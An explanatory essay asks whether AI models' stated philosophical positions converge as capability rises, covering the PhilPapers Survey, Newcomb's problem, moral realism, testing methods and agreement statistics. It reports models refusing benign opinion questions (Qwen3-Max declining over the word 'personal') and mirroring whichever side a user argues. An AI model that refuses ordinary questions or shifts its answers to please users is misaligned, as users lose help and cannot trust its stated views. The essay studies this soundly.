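# Whether AI systems' stated philosophical positions converge as they become more capable

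## The question and the ideas it rests on

Language models are the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. They learn from very large collections of text and will answer questions on almost any subject, including ones philosophers have not settled, such as whether people have free will, whether God exists, and whether some things would be wrong even if everyone approved of them. Since at least early 2025, researchers and amateurs have put lists of such questions to models from several companies and compared the replies. These comparisons raise the question, among others, of whether the replies become more similar as models become more capable.

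David Freeborn, a professor at Northeastern University's London campus, gave a range of models the 2020 PhilPapers Survey, a questionnaire written for professional philosophers. According to Northeastern University's *What Philosophical Views do AIs Take?*, he found that most of the models "often agree with each other, even when the philosophers tend to disagree". This is surprising because companies market some of these models, including Anthropic's Claude and xAI's Grok, as different in outlook. Outside philosophy, PsyPost's *Grok's views mirror other top AI models despite "anti-woke" branding* reported that Grok's answers on climate change, creationism and Donald Trump's honesty were close to those of other leading models. *The AIs seem like EAs* reports what models said when asked where they would give away some money. Five volunteered the principles of effective altruism, a movement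 that tries to find where a donation does the most good. Two more drew favourably on its frameworks or organisations, and the remaining three still ranked effective global health work first or second.

The agreement has limits. The Decoder's *Same prompt, different morals* describes a 2026 benchmark built from workplace dilemmas, such as a sales executive who demands confidential customer data before a deadline. Claude Opus 4.7 went along with only 24 per cent of the requests that would break a deontological principle, a moral rule that holds whatever the results. Grok 4.2 was the most consequentialist of the leading models, meaning its conduct depended most on results. Three models, including Opus 4.7, scored the responses by majority vote, so the exact figures deserve some caution. Anthropic also reported on its alignment research blog that some values cluster by company. For instance,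 Claude models gave more priority to "ethical responsibility", while OpenAI's models tended to favour efficiency. That result comes from the scenarios on which models' responses varied most, so it is a poor guide to how often models disagree in general.

### Three separate claims

People who remark that AI systems "are converging" on some philosophical view may have any of three claims in mind.

Convergence can mean three things. The first is **agreement across developers**, where models from different companies give the same answer at the same time. The second is a **trend with capability**, where models' answers change in step with their scores on general tests of ability. The third is **closeness to philosophers**, where models' answers move toward the views of professional philosophers.

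Any of these can hold without the other two. If every company's models had given the same answer to a question since the first chatbots appeared, there would be agreement across developers but no trend. The shared answer may also differ from the philosophers' answer. The models Freeborn tested favoured vegetarianism or veganism, whereas the most popular answer among philosophers, at 48 per cent, is that eating meat is permissible.

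A trend can also exist without agreement. If each new Claude model were more deontological than the last and each new Grok model more consequentialist, both companies' models would show a trend with capability, and the gap between them would widen. The Decoder's benchmark found such a gap between current models, but results from one date cannot show whether it is growing.

A group of AI systems whose answers matched those of philosophers would have to disagree among themselves, because philosophers do. In *Can Machines Philosophize?* (2025), a language model impersonated a population of physicists and a population of philosophers of science. The study compared the simulated groups' average agreement with each of 30 statements to that of real physicists and philosophers of science. The two sets of averages were close, even though the prompts for the simulated physicists gave little more than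 a disciplinary area and a career stage. Averages can match while the individual respondents, real or simulated, disagree with one another. The experiment also measured how well a model plays other people, not which position it takes when asked for its own answer. Conversely, if philosophers split evenly on a question and all models give the same answer, the models agree with one another but with only half of the profession.

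**Convergence** here means that the differences between developers' models narrow as capability rises. Showing it requires evidence of both agreement across developers and a trend with capability. Similar answers from five leading models at one time are evidence only of agreement, and successive models from a single company can show at most a trend. Models could converge on a view that few philosophers accept, so the definition doesn't require their positions to be close to those of philosophers.

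### Stated positions

A **stated position** is the answer a model gives when asked where it stands on a philosophical question. The term does not imply that the model believes the answer, and there are good reasons to leave that open.

Part of the reason is how people ask. In January 2025, *How different LLMs answered PhilPapers 2020 survey* asked five models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, how they would answer "if you had opinions", so their replies were hypothetical. Models often add reservations of their own, too. The eight models in *Analyzing the Ethical Logic of Eight Large Language Models* (2025) frequently prefaced their answers to moral dilemmas by saying they had no personal preferences, and then chose.

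Philosophers also disagree about whether a language model can have beliefs at all. *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026) surveys a range of views. Sceptics regard talk of a model's beliefs as a category mistake that comes from treating machines as people. Goldstein and Levinstein hold that models have internal states that represent the world, but doubt that these amount to beliefs, partly because a model's output can change with the wording of the prompt. Cappelen and Dever argue that models do have beliefs. They reason that people readily recognise when a model has answered a question, and that answering presupposes beliefs and intentions, so whatever justifies saying that a model answered also justifies saying that it has beliefs and intentions. Experiments have not resolved the dispute. Levinstein and Herrmann tested probes, small classifiers meant to detect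 from a model's internal activity whether it represents a statement as true. Probes trained on a set of statements did worse than chance on the negations of those statements, which suggests that they had picked up some surface feature that correlates with truth.

Freeborn advises against calling the answers "beliefs", because models often play a role that the prompt has suggested and may shift their answers under pressure in conversation. He still thinks the answers are worth collecting, since they show what models express in the kind of conversation that most users have with them.

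### The PhilPapers Survey

Most comparisons between models and philosophers rest on the **PhilPapers Survey**, which David Bourget and David Chalmers ran in 2009 and again in 2020. The 2009 survey put 30 questions to philosophers in 99 leading departments. In 2020 Bourget and Chalmers invited 7,685 philosophers, including regular faculty in Australia, Canada, Ireland, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States, and faculty elsewhere who publish in English. Of these, 1,785 (23 per cent) completed the survey, which now had 100 questions. Everyone received 40 of them, and each of the other 60 went to a random sixth of respondents, so everybody answered at least 50. The questions are brief. *PhilPapers Survey 2020* (2020), a discussion document published before the launch, lists them in forms such as "Free will: compatibilism, libertarianism, or no free will?" Compatibilism is the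 view that free will can exist even if prior causes determine everything. Respondents could "accept" an answer or "lean toward" it, and the published percentages add the two together. They could also endorse several answers, propose an alternative, call the question too unclear, say that there is no fact of the matter, or remain undecided.

Those last options affect any comparison with models. On Newcomb's problem, which the next part explains, about 30 per cent of the philosophers who recorded an opinion fell under "other", so a test that forces a model to pick one of the two main answers removes a response many of the humans gave. Bourget and Chalmers also acknowledge a bias toward traditional topics in English-speaking philosophy. They left out questions from non-Western and non-analytic traditions because they could not find enough that suited a multiple-choice format and that respondents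 would recognise. They do not offer the results as a guide to which views are true, since they think it unclear whether philosophy tends to converge on the truth.

### Newcomb's problem and three decision theories

The physicist William Newcomb invented **Newcomb's problem** in 1960. The textbook chapter *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* presents a version in which a person faces a transparent box containing £1,000 and a black box containing either £1,000,000 or nothing. The person can take the black box alone or both boxes, and wants only to end up with as much money as possible. A demon has already predicted the choice. She put the million in the black box if she predicted that the person would take only that box, and left it empty if she predicted that the person would take both. Many people have faced the choice before, and her predictions have almost always been correct.

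Decision theories are accounts of what it is rational to choose. Causal and evidential decision theory start from the same recipe: for each act, multiply the value of every possible outcome by its probability, add up the results, and choose the act with the highest total. They part company over which probabilities to use. Write U for the value of an outcome and Cr for the person's degree of confidence. For an act A that leads to outcomes O₁, O₂ and so on in states of the world S₁, S₂ and so on, the two totals are:

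- causal: U(O₁) × Cr(S₁) + U(O₂) × Cr(S₂) + …, where the act must have no causal influence on the states
- evidential: U(O₁) × Cr(S₁ given A) + U(O₂) × Cr(S₂ given A) + …

**Causal decision theory (CDT)** is the view that one should choose the act with the best expected effects. It recommends taking both boxes, because the demon has already either filled the black box or left it empty, and nothing the person does now can change its contents. In either case, taking both boxes yields £1,000 more. Defenders of CDT also imagine a friend who has seen inside the black box and wants to help. She would advise taking both boxes whether the black box is empty or holds the million, so the person can act on her advice without hearing it.

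**Evidential decision theory (EDT)** says that one should choose the act that would be the best news. It recommends taking only the black box, because that choice is strong evidence that the million is there. For someone 95 per cent confident that the demon has predicted correctly, whichever choice they make, taking one box has an expected value of £950,000 and taking both has an expected value of £51,000. Supporters point out that people who took one box nearly always left with a million, while people who took both nearly always left with a thousand. Defenders of CDT reply that those who took both boxes faced an empty black box, so they never had a chance at the million. More than 50 years of debate have produced no consensus.

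**Functional decision theory (FDT)** is the view that a person should choose as if setting the output of their decision procedure everywhere it is run. The demon can predict well only if she has worked out, in some form, what the person's way of deciding will produce. According to FDT, the person's decision settles that output both now and in the demon's earlier prediction. If the output is "one box", the demon will have foreseen it and filled the box. FDT therefore recommends taking one box, as EDT does, but for a different reason.

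EDT and FDT seem to disagree about a medical example in which a gene causes both a desire to smoke and cancer, while smoking itself is harmless. According to CDT, someone who enjoys smoking should therefore smoke. EDT seems to recommend giving up, because smoking would be evidence of the gene. Its defenders answer that anyone who notices the desire already has that evidence, so acting on it adds nothing. FDT agrees with CDT here, because the gene contains no prediction of how the smoker will decide. A model that answers "one box" could be applying EDT, FDT or neither, and a tester needs other cases to tell which.

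The gap between models and philosophers on Newcomb's problem also depends on which philosophers are counted. In *LLMs views on philosophy 2026* (2026), an informal test from February 2026, the two strongest models took one box in every run, an answer that 31 per cent of philosophers gave in the 2020 survey. The gap is wider for specialists in decision theory, 73 per cent of whom chose two boxes in *2020 PhilPapers Survey Results*, compared with 39 per cent of philosophers overall, although only 48 specialists answered.

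### Moral realism and anti-realism

**Moral realism** is the view that some moral claims are true independently of what anyone thinks. A realist who thinks torturing people for amusement is wrong thinks it would still be wrong if everyone approved of it. **Moral anti-realism** is the view that no moral claims are true in this way. Anti-realists hold several different positions, and a more detailed question in the survey names some of them. Expressivists hold that moral statements express attitudes, such as disapproval, rather than describe facts. Error theorists hold that moral statements are attempts to describe moral facts, but that no such facts exist, so the statements are false. Constructivists, whom writers usually class as anti-realists, accept that there are moral truths but hold that these depend on the attitudes or reasoning of those subject to them.

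The dispute belongs to metaethics, which studies what morality is rather than which acts are right. Two models, like two people, could give identical verdicts on every moral dilemma while one says that the verdicts report facts and the other that they express attitudes. A reader who commented on *LLMs views on philosophy 2026* described an exchange in which GPT-5 defended moral realism and Claude Opus 4.1 defended anti-realism, until GPT-5's arguments led Claude to concede. The anecdote is very weak evidence by itself, but it illustrates how a model's stated position on metaethics may change during a conversation.

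### How developers train models

A model's stated positions come from its training, which has two main stages. In **pretraining**, the model learns to predict the next word, or part of a word, in text from websites, books and articles, often trillions of words in total. Millière and Buckner describe the result as a "base model", which continues a passage plausibly but cannot reliably follow instructions or hold a conversation.

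In **post-training**, the developer turns the base model into an assistant. The developer first trains it on selected examples of prompts and good responses, then uses people's rankings of responses to adjust it to favour answers that are helpful, honest and harmless.

**Distillation** is training one model on the outputs of another. Developers often use it to give a small, cheap model some of the skill of a large one. Because the training material contains the larger model's answers, the small model can also pick up its opinions and habits of phrasing.

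Pretraining, post-training and distillation can each lead models to the same answer. Companies pretrain models on overlapping collections of text and aim for broadly similar assistants in post-training, and distillation can pass an answer directly from one model to the next. *Analyzing the Ethical Logic of Eight Large Language Models* attributes the models' knowledge of philosophical concepts mainly to pretraining, and links their habit of apologising and praising the question to a service manner learned in training.

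### Why the answer matters

People may one day rely on AI systems for answers to philosophical questions, such as whether moral facts exist or whether taking one box is the right choice in Newcomb's problem. Nobody can check those answers the way a programmer checks code by running it or a mathematician checks a proof line by line.

Forethought's *Can AI do philosophy?* gives a reason to think that such reliance could come quickly. Philosophy relies mostly on thought rather than physical experiments, so a rapid rise in AI ability could speed it up sooner than it speeds up sciences that have to wait for laboratory results. The author concedes that this does not establish that AI systems will be good at philosophy. Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, has a more practical concern in *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*. He says one task of philosophers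 is to work out how human concepts apply to unusual cases. An AI system faces the same task when it meets a situation unlike anything in its training, and how it extends a concept such as harm or consent to that situation will affect what it does.

When an answer cannot be checked directly, it can be sensible to trust what a panel of people agrees on, provided that the members formed their opinions separately. People may want to trust agreement among several AI models in the same way, but models that learned from much the same text, or from one another's outputs, may not have reached their answers separately.

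## Getting a position that a model will repeat

A single reply is a poor guide to a model's position. When one user asked DeepSeek R1 twice whether a priori knowledge (knowledge that does not depend on experience) exists, the model answered yes the first time and no the second. A comparison based on only one of those replies could have found that R1 agreed with a rival company's model, or that it disagreed.

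To get a more dependable answer, the tester decides whether the model must choose from a list or may answer freely, words the question, and asks it many times. The tester then rewords the question, reorders the options, varies how much the model reasons before answering, and records refusals and hedges as results. Any of these steps can change the outcome.

### Choosing the form of the answer

In a forced-choice test, the model must pick from a fixed list, which makes replies easy to count. DTBench is a forced-choice test of 537 questions about problems like Newcomb's. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, describes 407 of them as **capability questions**, which have correct answers, such as what causal decision theory (CDT) recommends in a given case. The other 130 are **attitude questions**, which ask what the model itself favours and have no agreed correct answer.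 Only attitude questions can reveal a stated position, because a model can correctly report that CDT takes both boxes and still recommend taking one.

Nogueira, Bonás and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion*, object that forced choice hides two common chatbot behaviors. A model that would tell an ordinary user it has no opinions must still pick an answer, which the tester records as a preference. And because no user states a view in a questionnaire, the tester cannot see whether the model would have sided with the user.

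Free answers avoid both problems, but somebody has to interpret them. *Beyond Social Pressure* (Au and Noronha, 2026) measured how often models gave up a position under philosophical argument. Two people independently judged whether the model had given way in 30 of the replies, and they agreed on 70 per cent of them. Their kappa, a statistic that is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect, was only 0.395. A language model acting as judge did about as well against the human labels, so the difficulty seems to lie mostly in the replies, many of which concede something without giving up the position. A tester can reduce the problem by letting the model answer freely, then asking it to choose, and checking that the two answers match.

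### Wording the question

A very short question leaves the model to fill in the details. For *Every Major LLM Endorses Newcomb One-Boxing*, a blogger asked each model "Would you one-box or two-box in Newcomb's problem?" with web search turned off. OpenAI's o4-mini chose one box on the assumption that the predictor was more than 99 per cent reliable. That figure was not in the question, so the answer is a position on o4-mini's version of the problem. A fuller prompt would state the predictor's accuracy and the sums in the boxes.

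A single word in a prompt can also affect whether a model gives its position. In early 2026 a tester asked seven models for their "personal" answers to Newcomb's problem and the Sleeping Beauty problem, with a percentage confidence in each. In the second problem, researchers put Beauty to sleep and toss a coin. They wake her once if it lands heads, or twice if it lands tails, erasing her memory of the first waking. When she wakes, how confident should she be that the coin landed heads? "Thirders" say one third and "halfers" say one half. All seven models took one box and gave the thirder answer. When the tester asked Qwen3-Max, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, for its personal answers again, it declined. It later declined a third problem because of the same word. The other six models never refused. Since Qwen3-Max had answered the first request, "personal" seems to have made a refusal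 more likely but not certain.

Telling a model whose opinion to consider can reverse its answer. In PhilBench, an informal comparison of models on philosophical questions, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 took both boxes in Newcomb's problem under the default wording. It took one box when the prompt told it to ignore the consensus among philosophers and think about its own position. PhilBench reported in August 2026 that this instruction made a big difference even to the most capable models, and interpreted that as a sign of some deference in their replies.

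It is hard to say which of Fable 5's two answers is its own. Its default answer is the one most decision theorists give, so it may have been repeating expert opinion. But telling a model to ignore philosophers also hints that the user expects a different answer from theirs, and a model that tends to please users could give one for that reason. Until somebody tries instructions that push in other directions, it is fairest to report both answers with the prompt that produced each.

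### How many times to ask

A chatbot usually picks each word at random from among the likely ones, so the same prompt can produce different answers. The tester is therefore estimating how often the model would give a particular answer if asked a very large number of times.

Suppose a model takes one box in 16 of 20 runs, or 80 per cent. The standard error, which measures how far such an estimate typically falls from the true share, is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 20), or about 0.09. The 95 per cent margin is 1.96 times that, about 18 percentage points, so the true share could plausibly be from 62 to 98 per cent. If the model takes one box in 80 of 100 runs, the standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 100), or 0.04, and the margin is about 8 points. Halving the margin takes four times as many runs.

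This formula is an approximation and is inaccurate with few runs or with shares near 0 or 100 per cent. Wilson's method is more accurate in these cases, and gives a range of 58 to 92 per cent for 16 out of 20. When all 20 runs agree, the simple formula gives a margin of zero, which cannot be right. A model that gave the other answer 14 per cent of the time would still give the same answer in all 20 runs about 5 per cent of the time.

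The margin of error on the difference between two models is wider than the margin on either model alone. If one model takes one box in 80 per cent of its runs and another does so in 60 per cent, with 20 runs each, the gap is 20 points and its margin is about 28. With 100 runs each, the margin is about 12 points and the same gap would be convincing.

The confidence figures that models give also vary. During the test of the seven models, ChatGPT offered two alternative replies to a single follow-up question. It was more confident about Sleeping Beauty than about Newcomb's problem in one reply, and less confident in the other.

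DeepSeek R1's reversal may be unusual. In *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (2026), eight models judged the persuasiveness of the same arguments three times. Seven were consistent, with kappas between 0.74 and 0.90. The exception, MiniMax-M2.5, had a kappa of 0.44 and gave the same judgement in all three runs on only 58.5 per cent of items. Those judgements were about other people's arguments, but *Self-Referential Induction Increases Response Instability Relative to Unresolvable and Verifiable Questions* (2026) reports something similar for philosophy. Answers to uncheckable philosophical questions varied more across runs than answers to questions with a known solution. They varied much less than models' statements about their own experience after a prompt designed to make them focus on themselves. The comparison with known solutions rests on only four questions, which the models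 always got right.

Running the same prompt a thousand times measures very precisely how the model responds to that prompt, but gives no information about how it would respond to another.

### Rewording the question and reordering the options

Models' answers can change with wording even when a question has a correct answer. In *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025), models answered several paraphrases of each question from standard tests. On average, a model gave at least two different answers to 15 to 30 per cent of the questions.

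A fair test of whether a model will repeat its position needs paraphrases that don't change the question. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) describes a strict method for paraphrasing questions about whether a model would protect a living thing before an object. In one question, a dog and a watercolour are both out in the rain, and whichever the person moves second stays wet for another minute. Each rewrite had to keep the same facts, numbers and two options in the same order, and could not add a hazard, a moral rule or a third option. Two judges checked each rewrite, and the researchers discarded it if either judge found a fault. On the remaining 262 questions, four models showed no statistically reliable change in how often they put the living thing first.

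This is consistent with the result for standard tests. The dog-and-watercolour study measured an overall rate across hundreds of questions, and that rate can hold steady while answers to individual questions change in both directions. Checking whether a model answers one particular question, such as Newcomb's, the same way after rewording therefore requires testing paraphrases of that question.

The rewrites kept the options in their original order, so the study could not detect an effect of order. Kabir and colleagues (2025), whose work Nogueira and colleagues review, found that reordering the options alone made answers unstable. Researchers can control for this with little extra work by reversing the order in half the runs. The blogger's Newcomb question always named one-boxing first, so a preference for the first option would have looked like a preference for one-boxing.

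It also helps to include a version that avoids the problem's usual vocabulary. A model trained on many online discussions of Newcomb's problem may recognise the name and repeat the usual verdict. Describing the boxes and the predictor in unfamiliar terms tests whether the model gives the same answer without that cue.

### Varying the reasoning effort

Many current models can write out long reasoning before they reply, and developers let users set how long the reasoning is. Longer reasoning might produce an objection to the model's first answer, or more reasons for it.

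There is little evidence about which happens. Au and Noronha put 90 questions to OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B at low and medium effort. It gave up its position, at least in part, on 28.9 per cent of them at low effort and 36.7 per cent at medium effort. If the two sets of replies are treated as separate samples, the margin of error on that 8-point gap is about 14 points, so chance could easily explain it. The DTBench paper also looked for a link between effort and attitudes in recent models, but its results were too noisy to show much.

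Since the effect is unknown, testers should report the effort setting and compare models at similar settings. In *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index*, Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2026) ran every model at its highest effort to measure reasoning on questions that experiments cannot settle. That makes sense for measuring ability, but most people use chatbots at ordinary settings, so a survey of the answers they receive should cover those settings too.

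### Recording refusals and hedges

The headline figure can depend on how a tester treats refusals, so a reader needs the figures both with and without them. For example, a model might face Newcomb's problem 100 times, take one box 40 times, take both 10 times and decline to answer 50 times. Its most common response is to decline, but the tester could correctly report that it takes one box 40 per cent of the time including refusals, or 80 per cent excluding them.

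Refusals also depend on how the conversation goes. When Nogueira and colleagues had a simulated user ask for the model's opinion, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick refused in 29.8 per cent of conversations. It often refused one user and answered another on the same topic, so a tester who tried only one version of the question could have recorded either result. When the user argued a case without asking for an opinion, no model in the study refused in more than 1 per cent of conversations.

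Replacing a model's refusal with another model's answer would also make a survey of positions inaccurate, because it would record one model's view under another model's name. When Claude Fable 5 refused a question in the Conceptual Reasoning Index, Cooper and colleagues used the reply of another Anthropic model, Claude Opus 5. This makes sense in a test of ability if users would also get the fallback model's reply.

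Hedged answers need their own categories. If a test offers models the PhilPapers Survey's non-committal options, hedges will not be recorded as commitments. In free answers, the tester can count how often the model qualifies its choice and report the count with the choice.

### Arguing back

A model may give the same answer across a hundred runs and several paraphrases of the question, and still change it when a user objects. The tester who asked seven models about Sleeping Beauty later showed Claude a series of posts defending another answer and spent some time explaining the reasoning. Claude sometimes adopted the "double halfer" view, with 55 per cent confidence. On this view, Beauty should be 50 per cent confident in heads when she wakes and remain so after learning that this is her first waking.

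Nogueira and colleagues tested this on a larger scale, with 13 models and 38 topics in Brazilian Portuguese. Six were philosophical, including God's existence, free will and whether AI systems can be conscious. Claude Opus 4.6 played users who were undecided about a claim, agreed with it or disagreed with it. The user either asked for the model's opinion, pressing harder over five turns, or argued without asking for an opinion. Another model judged whether the final reply agreed with the claim, disagreed, stayed neutral or refused.

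The researchers counted a model as mirroring the user on a topic if it sided with both the user who agreed and the user who disagreed. The median model did this on 50 per cent of topics when the user asked for its opinion and on 79 per cent when the user argued. Llama 4 Maverick kept to the same side with both users on 21 per cent of topics in the first version and 3 per cent in the second. Some models were no less consistent under argument. Claude Opus 4.6 kept to one side on 55 per cent of topics in both versions, and Kimi K2, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, went from 55 to 61 per cent.

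Their results for veganism are relevant to Freeborn's finding that models favour vegetarian or vegan diets. When the user asked whether veganism is an ethical imperative, nearly all the large models mirrored the user. Both results could be right, since someone can favour a vegetarian diet without thinking veganism is obligatory, but the mirroring suggests that a model's survey answer on eating animals might not last long in conversation. Their study ran only one conversation for each combination of model, topic, user and version, so a model whose replies vary from run to run could appear to mirror the user by luck.

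Philosophical argument has a similar effect. In one of Au and Noronha's tests, the user cites Daniel Dennett's theory of consciousness to argue that a stable commitment to avoiding harm is only a story put together after the fact, and asks whether that changes the model's position. Across 90 questions and a range of challenges, the rate at which models conceded at least something ranged from 23.3 per cent for Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super to 86.7 per cent for Ministral 8B, a small model from the French company Mistral AI. Models conceded completely much less often, at 12.2 per cent or less. A model's resistance to one argument did not predict its resistance to several. When the argument continued, Nemotron conceded more in 31.6 per cent of cases, while Llama 3.3 took back some of its concessions in 47 per cent.

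Some of this movement is reasonable, because a good objection should change a model's position. In *Beyond One-Way Influence* (2025), people debating with models most often used step-by-step logical argument, which changed the model's response 41 per cent of the time. But the strength of the argument cannot explain all of the movement. In *Challenging the Evaluator* (2025), all but one of the models were more likely to adopt a counterargument when a user made it in reply to them than when they judged the same argument as neutral evaluators. The models accepted one casual style of objection 84.5 per cent of the time, compared with 56.1 per cent for the rebuttals in the main comparison.

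A single challenge cannot separate these explanations. *Do language models have consistent moral views* describes a test in which Llama, Mistral and Qwen models answered moral questions from writers such as Confucius and Machiavelli three times before a challenge and three times after it. A switch from three "yes" answers to three "no" answers counted as a full flip. This is unlikely to happen by luck, since a model answering at random would make that switch once in 64 attempts on average. The write-up notes that a model that holds firm may have a real pattern of reasoning or may just be less agreeable, and that a model that flips may have met a strong argument or may just be eager to please. Challenging a model from both sides separates these explanations better. If it gives up its answer when one user attacks it, and gives up the opposite answer when another user attacks that, it is following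 the user.

### Checking whether a model's answers fit together

Repeating a question shows whether a model gives the same answer each time, but not whether that answer is consistent with its answers to related questions. ACCoRD, one of the three tests in the Conceptual Reasoning Index, measures that consistency.

The basic idea is that a claim A must be at least as probable as A and another claim B together, because A is true whenever both are. Let A be "moral realism is true" and B be "most philosophers will eventually accept moral realism". A model that gives A 40 per cent and "A and B" 55 per cent has contradicted itself, whether or not moral realism is true. Cooper and colleagues put each question to a separate instance of the same model, so neither instance can see the other's answer and adjust to it.

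ACCoRD contains nearly 14,000 such constraints of 18 types, some about probabilities and others about the order in which a model ranks options. Language models wrote them and an automated process checked them. Team members then checked and approved 567, and only those count toward the index. As of August 2026 the best models still scored well below 100, which would mean perfect consistency. GPT-4's score is based on partial data because it refused to fully answer 18 per cent of the items. Claude Fable 5 answered 98 per cent of DTBench's capability questions correctly, so a model can be accurate about what each decision theory recommends and still give inconsistent probabilities on philosophical questions.

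Random variation can cause some failures on ACCoRD. If a model's estimate for A moves by ten points from run to run, it will sometimes fall below the estimate for "A and B" by chance. Averaging several runs of each question would show how much of the inconsistency is noise. The failure rate also depends on how strictly researchers count. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that, for any model and subject, at most 0.206 per cent of the pairs of statements it examined satisfied four such rules. It allowed an error of only one part in 100 million, so a tiny rounding difference would count as a failure.

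*Are language models rational?* (2024) raises a deeper objection. A model trained on inconsistent text should end up with inconsistent beliefs if it has captured the text properly, so it is unclear why anyone should demand logical consistency of it. It is also unclear what it would mean for a model to believe something to a degree of 40 per cent. The objection is strongest against claims about what models believe, whereas ACCoRD tests what they report. A person who asks for two probabilities and receives an impossible pair cannot use both, whether or not the model believes either. A model could also satisfy the rule about A and B without considering either claim, by answering "50 per cent" to every question.

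### What a result must pass

One reply can stand for a model's stated position once it has met conditions like these:

- In about 100 runs, the model gives the answer so often that the low end of the margin stays above half of all runs, with refusals included in the total.
- The same answer comes out ahead in several paraphrases that independent judges accept as equivalent, with the options in either order, and under different instructions about whose opinion to consider.
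- It comes out ahead at both low and high reasoning effort.
- The model still gives it when a user argues for it and when another argues against it.
- The model's answers to closely related questions do not contradict it.

The figures of 100 runs and one half are conventions, and a tester could defend others. The condition about users who argue is the hardest to meet. It is also the most open to dispute, because a model that changes its answer after a good argument may be reasoning well. An answer that meets every other condition still belongs in a survey, described as the answer the model gives before anyone objects. Fable 5's answer to Newcomb's problem fails one of those other conditions, since it depends on whether the prompt tells the model to ignore philosophers. If a survey listed Fable 5 simply as a one-boxer or a two-boxer, the label would reflect which prompt the surveyors chose.

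## Measuring agreement and its change with capability

Once a tester has a dependable answer from each model, they can measure how similar the answers are and then check whether the similarity increases as models become more capable. Researchers use several statistics to measure similarity, and these can give very different results for the same answers.

### How alike two models' answers are

The simplest measure is raw agreement, the share of questions on which two models give the same answer. Suppose two models answer ten yes-or-no philosophical questions. Both answer yes to seven and no to one, and they disagree on the other two, so their raw agreement is 80 per cent.

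This is less impressive than it looks, because each model said yes to eight of the ten questions. Two models that said yes 80 per cent of the time, whatever the question, would both say yes with probability 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 and both say no with probability 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. They would agree on 68 per cent of questions by chance. **Cohen's kappa** is the share of the possible agreement beyond chance that two respondents reach:

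kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

For these two models, kappa is (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.375, so their agreement is a little over a third of the way from chance to perfect.

Correcting for chance agreement makes a big difference when nearly all the answers fall on one side. In *Statistically Significant Results On Biases and Errors of LLMs* (2025), three models labelled the same texts in several categories. In one category they agreed on a high percentage of labels, but only because all three answered "false" for nearly every text, and kappa was low. The average kappa across all comparisons was 0.118, while researchers often require at least 0.60 from human annotators.

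Kappa has its own problem with philosophical questions, because "yes" has no fixed meaning across them. If a tester replaces "Does God exist?" with "Is atheism true?", a model that said yes will now say no, even though its view hasn't changed. Suppose the tester reverses three of the seven questions to which both models said yes. Each model now says yes to five of the ten. They still agree on eight, but chance agreement falls to 0.50 and kappa rises from 0.375 to 0.60, although neither model has changed its position. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar objection about multiple-choice tests, where a tester can shuffle the options, so "option A" has no fixed meaning.

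Kappa also fails when both models say yes to every question, because observed and chance agreement are then both 1 and the formula divides zero by zero. Goel and colleagues report a kappa of 0 for a case like this. If questions are worded so that every model says yes, a reader who saw only kappa would conclude that the models had nothing in common.

Goel and colleagues propose replacing kappa with Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement (CAPA). First, CAPA uses the probability that a model gives to each option, while kappa uses only the model's top choice. A model that splits 49 to 51 between two options is almost identical to one that splits 51 to 49, though their top choices differ. Second, CAPA calculates chance agreement from each model's accuracy, as the probability that both models are right plus the probability that both pick the same wrong option. This second change doesn't help with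 attitude questions, which have no correct answers. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) has the same limit, because it measures how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong.

Probabilities can also be used to measure agreement on philosophical questions. If one model takes one box in Newcomb's problem with probability p and another with probability q, their replies will match with probability pq + (1 − p)(1 − q). Two models that each take one box 60 per cent of the time match in only 52 per cent of paired replies, although a survey would list both as one-boxers. Two models at 95 per cent match in 90.5 per cent. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, apply the same idea to repeated samples. They asked each of 38 models every question five times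 and compared each of one model's replies with each of the other's, giving up to 25 comparisons per question for each pair of models.

Tieman and Markou also estimate chance agreement differently. For each pair of models, they measure how often the other 36 models' wrong answers coincide on each question, so a question with one very tempting wrong answer has a high baseline. A tester could adapt this to questions without right answers by using all the other models' replies. This would solve the wording problem, since reversing a question would reverse every model's answer to it. But if all 38 models gave the same answer, the baseline would also be 100 per cent and no pair would stand out. A baseline taken from other models can therefore identify pairs that are unusually alike, but not agreement that all the models share, which is usually what people mean when they say that AI systems are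 converging.

For philosophical questions, the least misleading main figure is probably raw agreement across paired replies, reported for each question alongside the answers. Kappa is a useful addition if the tester also reports it with some questions reversed.

Models that rank items in the same order may still grade them differently, so graded answers need a check for both. *A systematic comparison of Large Language Models for automated assignment assessment* (2025) had models mark programming assignments. The rank correlations between models, which measure whether they put the assignments in the same order, ranged from about 0.55 to 0.89. But some models seldom gave the same mark as others, so their kappa, which measures agreement on marks beyond chance, rarely exceeded 0.30. Two models could likewise rank ten philosophical claims in the same order of plausibility while one "accepts" the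 claims that the other only "leans toward".

### Spread within a model and distance from philosophers

**Shannon entropy** measures how varied a set of answers is. If a model gives answer i with probability pᵢ, its entropy in bits is the sum of −pᵢ log₂ pᵢ over all the answers. A model that always takes one box has an entropy of 0, and one that takes one box half the time has an entropy of 1 bit. At 80 per cent the entropy is 0.72 bits, and at 95 per cent it is 0.29. If a tester counts refusals as a third answer, the maximum rises from 1 bit to 1.58.

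Entropy does not depend on which answer a model favours, so a model that takes one box in Newcomb's problem 95 per cent of the time has the same entropy as one that takes both boxes 95 per cent of the time. If every company's models became more consistent, their entropy would fall even if their models were moving toward opposite answers. A model may also have high entropy because it has no firm position, or because it interprets a vague question differently from run to run.

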